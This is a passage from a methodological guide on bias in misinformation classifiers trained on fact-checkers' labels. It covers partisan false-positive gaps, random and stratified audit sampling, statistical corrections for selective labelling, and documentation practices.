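All five classifiers wrongly flagged articles from credible conservative-leaning sites more often than articles from credible liberal-leaning ones. The difference remained statistically significant for four of them after correction for multiple comparisons. Four of the five also flagged small credible sites more often than large ones. Credible articles about scandals, such as the one over Hillary Clinton's emails, were wrongly flagged more often than articles about policy or the election itself.

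The classifier that relied on who shared an article had the highest F1, at 0.42, but also the largest political gap. Its false-positive rate was 40 points higher for conservative-leaning sites. The style-based classifier had a gap of only 10 points and an F1 of 0.39, so choosing it would greatly reduce the bias while lowering F1 by only 0.03. By contrast, Bozarth and Budak found that any reduction in bias by outlet size or topic came with a large loss of performance.

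They suggest two explanations for the political gap. The training data contained few liberal-leaning fake-news sites, so classifiers may have learned to associate conservative language with fake news. Alternatively, some mainstream conservative outlets may have repeated false stories, in which case some of the apparent false positives were correct. Somebody would have to check the flagged articles to settle this, because labels for whole sites often don't fit individual articles, as Park and colleagues found.

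Researchers who use verdicts may not have enough true examples to compare a classifier's error rates between parties. Suppose a classifier flags as false 10 of 100 accurate statements by Democrats and 20 of 100 by Republicans. The difference is 10 points, but the 95 per cent margin of error is about as large. LIAR-New's 294 true statements are too few to compare parties within each topic.

### Auditing unchecked material

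The only direct way to measure error rates in use is to label a random sample of the material the classifier will be used on. The researcher defines that material, such as all English-language news articles published in one month, and draws the sample without regard to how suspicious any item looks. At least two people then research each item, using the same definition of "fake" as in the training labels and without seeing the classifier's output.

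If 2 per cent of articles are fake, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 fakes. The margin of error on the prevalence is 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval instead, because it is more reliable for samples of moderate size. Here the Wilson interval is 1.3 to 3.1 per cent.

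The share of fakes also depends on whether the total includes articles with no checkable claim. If a sample of 1,000 articles contains 20 fakes and 600 uncheckable articles, the fakes are 2 per cent of the sample but 5 per cent of the checkable articles. Researchers should state which percentage they are reporting.

The sample gives a fairly precise estimate of the false-positive rate because it includes about 980 true articles. If the classifier flags 98 of them, the rate is 10 per cent, give or take 2 points. The estimate of recall is much less precise because the sample has only 20 fakes. If the classifier catches 16 of them, its recall could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent.

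Getting a random sample of social media posts can be difficult. For their European survey, Science Feedback and its partners asked platforms for one under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but only LinkedIn supplied it, according to *SIMODS Report 2* (2026). TikTok and YouTube gave access to their data interfaces, which took extra work to use.

### Sampling by score

An audit can find more fakes for the same effort by oversampling articles that the classifier flags. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 articles are fake, and the classifier has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. It flags 11,600 articles, including 1,800 fakes, and passes 88,400, including 200 fakes. Instead of reading 1,000 random articles, the researcher reads 500 from each group. The researcher then has to weight the results by each group's share of all articles, 11.6 and 88.4 per cent.

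| | 1,000 at random | 500 flagged and 500 unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes the readers can expect to find | 20 | 79 |
| Margin of error for prevalence | ±0.9 points | ±0.5 points |
| Approximate margin of error for recall | ±13 points | ±17 points |

A random sample would need about 2,800 articles to estimate prevalence as precisely. But the estimate of recall gets slightly worse, because the readers can expect to find only one fake among the 500 unflagged articles, and each one they find represents about 177 that the classifier missed.

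Dividing the articles into more bands may help. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a program that finds paragraphs about wages. Sampling 60 paragraphs from each tenth of the score range reduced the variance of the recall estimate by a factor of almost three compared with random sampling. But in a test reported in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), simply dividing the sample by the model's predictions was no more precise than random sampling, and an adaptive version was at most 14 per cent more efficient. The method works well only if the scores separate the classes well, which is often what the researcher is trying to find out.

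Every article also needs some chance of being chosen. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), a study of cancer misinformation on Reddit, used several language models to preselect posts, kept only those the models agreed on, and gave 200 from each class to experts in cancer care. This was a sensible way to collect examples without making the experts read thousands of harmless posts. But posts on which the models disagreed could not enter the sample, so weighting cannot turn the 400 labels into an estimate for Reddit as a whole.

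### An extra sample of unchecked rumours

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) included a partial audit of this kind. The researchers collected about 126,000 Twitter cascades (chains of retweets that start from one tweet) of rumours that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. False rumours spread farther and faster than true ones, but the fact-checkers might have picked unusual rumours or drawn extra attention to them.

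Vosoughi and colleagues therefore built a second sample that no fact-checker had examined. They ran a rumour-detection program on 3 million English-language tweets from 2016 and had three students use web searches to investigate the rumours it found. The students worked independently and discarded anything that one of the six organisations had already checked. They agreed on 90 per cent of 13,240 cascades, with a kappa of 0.88. False rumours again spread farther and faster than true ones, with results almost identical to those from the main sample.

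This is good evidence that selection by fact-checkers did not produce the main finding. It is a weaker guide to how a classifier would perform on ordinary tweets, because the program selected tweets that looked like rumours. Many cascades may also have concerned the same rumour, so the students may have made far fewer than 13,240 separate judgments. A researcher could still copy the design by running a classifier on a second sample like this and comparing its error rates with those on fact-checked claims.

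### Corrections and their assumptions

If the tests show label bias, researchers can reduce it in several ways, each of which relies on an assumption about how the labels came about.

| Correction | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Reweighting | Recorded features explain which items fact-checkers chose, and every kind of item had some chance |
| Matching on words | The words of an article capture whatever distorts the labels |
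| Learning from positive and unlabelled examples | The checked fakes are a random sample of all fakes |
| Noise-tolerant losses | Wrong labels occur at random |
| Large sets of coarse labels | The variety of outlets makes up for wrong labels |
| Abstention | The classifier is unsure when it is likely to be wrong |

**Reweighting** makes each training example count in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. In the earlier example, where fact-checkers examined 25 per cent of health posts and 1 per cent of sport posts, each health post would get a weight of 4 and each sport post a weight of 100. This works if only the topic affected selection. But no dataset records journalists' suspicions, and no weight can make up for missing statements, such as those of members of Congress whom PolitiFact never checked. A random audit could supply better weights, but 20 fakes spread over five topics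 would leave only about four per topic.

**Matching on words** tries to find words that indicate falsehood regardless of subject. *Improving Generalizability of Fake News Detection Methods using Propensity Score Matching* applies a method from medical statistics, where researchers compare treated patients with similar untreated ones. Here the "treatment" is a word:

1. For each word, a model estimates how likely every article is to contain it. This probability is the propensity score.
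2. The program pairs each article that contains the word with one that does not but has a similar score.
3. It tests whether the word still goes with the fake label within these pairs, and ranks the words by the result.

The researchers trained classifiers on FakeNewsNet's political stories and tested them on its celebrity stories, and vice versa. Choosing words by matching instead of by frequency raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.68 in one case and from 0.63 to 0.67 in the other. The top words from the political stories changed from "trump", "obama", "senator", "donald" and "action" to "makes", "leaves", "confirmed", "nightmare" and "inside".

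The new words are less tied to politics, but an AUC of 0.68 is still poor, and choosing words by frequency was a weak baseline. As the paper acknowledges, matching corrects only for variables the researcher can observe, so it can't correct for a journalist's reason for doubting a story.

**Learning from positive and unlabelled examples** needs no true examples, so it might suit an organisation like FactCheck.org that drops accurate claims. The classifier learns from checked fakes and from a large collection of unlabelled texts, which may be fake or true. *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection as Positive Unlabelled Learning* (2020) builds on a method by Elkan and Noto, who assumed that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. If fact-checkers catch a constant share *c* of fakes, then for any text *x*

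P(checked and fake | *x*) = *c* × P(fake | *x*).

The researcher can estimate the probability that a text is a checked fake and divide it by *c*, the share of fakes that fact-checkers catch. If *c* is 10 per cent and a text has a 4 per cent chance of being a checked fake, it has a 40 per cent chance of being fake.

But fact-checkers prefer clear, prominent claims, so *c* is unlikely to be constant. In the earlier example, fact-checkers caught 10 per cent of the fake photographs and 4 per cent of the fake economic statistics. Using the average of 7 per cent for *c* gives estimates of 14 per cent for photographs and 6 per cent for statistics, while the correct figure for both is 10 per cent. These estimates are still closer to it than the 19 and 4.5 per cent from correcting for prevalence alone, because they don't depend on how fact-checkers choose true items.

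Researchers have also used the approach on news. *Recent Trends in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2023) describes a version by de Souza and colleagues that passes labels on to unlabelled articles. This reduces the amount of labelling needed but does not make the original labels more representative.

**Noise-tolerant losses** reduce the influence of wrong labels during training. The standard penalty for a text labelled fake, −log *p*, grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so one wrong label can have a large effect. A penalty of 1 − *p* for fake labels and *p* for true ones can never exceed 1. It also has a useful property. If the penalty with the correct label would be *L*, the penalty with the wrong one is 1 − *L*. When a share *e* of labels is wrong at random, the average penalty is

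(1 − *e*)*L* + *e*(1 − *L*) = (1 − 2*e*)*L* + *e*.

As long as *e* is below one half, whatever minimises *L* also minimises this, so the noise doesn't change which classifier is best.

The argument fails when errors follow a pattern, as errors in labels taken from verdicts often do. Some related methods replace labels that look wrong and could also discard surprising true statements, the examples a classifier most needs from a mainly fake archive. *A Novel Perspective for Positive-Unlabeled Learning via Noisy Labels* (Tanaka, Ikami and Aizawa, 2021) treats unlabelled items as having unreliable labels and reports better results than earlier methods on several benchmark datasets. The results are encouraging but are not evidence that the method can handle the way fact-checkers select claims.

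Large sets of coarse labels expose a classifier to more outlets but contain more wrong labels. Kishi and colleagues added 407,970 NELA articles to each of their three smaller datasets and gave every article its outlet's rating. Macro-F1 fell by an average of 0.7 points when they tested on the same dataset and rose by 27 points when they tested on a different one.

Most of that gain came from NELA rather than from the combination. BERT trained on NELA alone beat the combined version in five of the six tests on a different dataset. It scored 0.96 on ISOT, though it may have done so partly by recognizing outlets, since ISOT's labels also follow the source. On FakeNewsNet, which depends less directly on outlet ratings, it scored only 0.60. A Llama 3.1 model not trained on any of these datasets did equally well there.

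Kishi and colleagues also tried using the NELA articles without their labels. They trained BERT to give the same answer when they slightly altered its internal representation of a text. This raised scores within a dataset by 0.7 points on average but often did little for scores on other datasets. It lowered the Kaggle version's macro-F1 on ISOT from 0.82 to 0.62. They suggest that the method spread the original dataset's biases to the unlabelled articles.

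**Abstention** lets the classifier leave difficult items to a human reviewer. It can help with selection bias when the researcher knows the selection ratio only roughly. If the ratio is between 2 and 10, the right threshold is between 0.67 and 0.91. The classifier can then flag items that score above 0.91, pass those below 0.67 and send the rest to the reviewer.

Letting a classifier decline claims it is unsure about relies on confidence scores that are accurate for the checked set. It does not help with confident mistakes. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognise Reuters might be very confident that an accurate article from a small local newspaper is fake. Two-class labels also give a classifier no examples of claims it should decline.

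Fact-checkers don't choose fakes at random or record everything that affects their choices, so the evidence on selection counts most clearly against reweighting and learning from positive and unlabelled examples. Noise-tolerant losses don't directly address selection by fact-checkers. Coarse labels don't either, but they avoid it because NELA includes articles that nobody fact-checked. They introduce errors from the outlet ratings instead.

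### What the documentation should include

Anyone who builds a classifier has to decide whose judgment of the truth to use, and Domínguez Hernández and colleagues observe that technical papers rarely discuss what this implies. The guide asks researchers to explain in every paper why their data suit the conclusion, even if this takes only a paragraph. For a dataset built from verdicts, the documentation should include:

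- the original verdict, the fact-checker, the address and the date for each item, beside the two-class label
- how the researchers matched texts to claims, and how many matches were correct in a hand-checked sample of each class
- the mapping, the reason for it and the number of items with each original verdict
- the source of the true examples, and how well words, dates or outlets alone predict the label
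- the fact-checkers' selection rules, and the topics, languages and speakers that are missing or rare
- a recommended split that keeps outlets, periods and claims apart
- the uses for which nobody has tested the labels

The last item matters because the same classifier can be good enough for one job and harmful in another.

### Matching the classifier to the job

**Ranking claims for human review** tolerates the most error. A fact-checker who reads the 50 most suspicious posts each day loses a few minutes to each false alarm. If every score is too high but the order is right, no harm is done. The serious errors push a type of fake so far down the list that nobody sees it. If the newsroom then retrains the classifier on its new verdicts, the classifier will keep missing these fakes. Replacing five of the 50 daily posts with random ones would help prevent this and produce about 1,800 audit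 labels a year.

**Automatic removal** can still work if the classifier misses some fakes, which would have stayed online anyway, but not if it raises many false alarms. Bozarth and Budak recommend precision over recall for high-stakes uses like this. The researcher needs a very low false-positive rate on ordinary material and has to check it separately for each political side and for small outlets. To show that the rate is below 0.2 per cent, the researcher would need about 1,500 randomly chosen true items with no false alarms.

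**Measuring prevalence** can tolerate mistakes about individual posts if the researcher knows how common they are. A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is

prevalence = (*q* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*),

where *q* is the share of posts the classifier flags, *R* is its recall and *F* its false-positive rate. With *q* at 11.6 per cent, *R* at 90 and *F* at 10, the prevalence is 2 per cent. But if *F* is really 11 per cent, the answer falls to 0.8 per cent, and at 12 per cent it is negative. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for pregnant victims, warns that the corrected count becomes meaningless when cases are as rare as one in a thousand. It therefore applies the correction only to preselected reports, most of which are real cases. Misinformation researchers could preselect posts by searching for known rumours, but they would then miss new ones.

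Changes over time are easier to measure, because *R* and *F* only have to stay the same. If the flagged share rises from 11.6 to 12.4 per cent, prevalence has risen by about 1 point whether *F* is 10 or 11 per cent. The comparison fails if an event changes the error rates. Bozarth and Budak's classifiers raised more false alarms on articles about scandals, so a month full of scandals could raise *F*. A 1-point rise in *F* would look like a rise of about 1.2 points in misinformation, even if nobody had published more of it.
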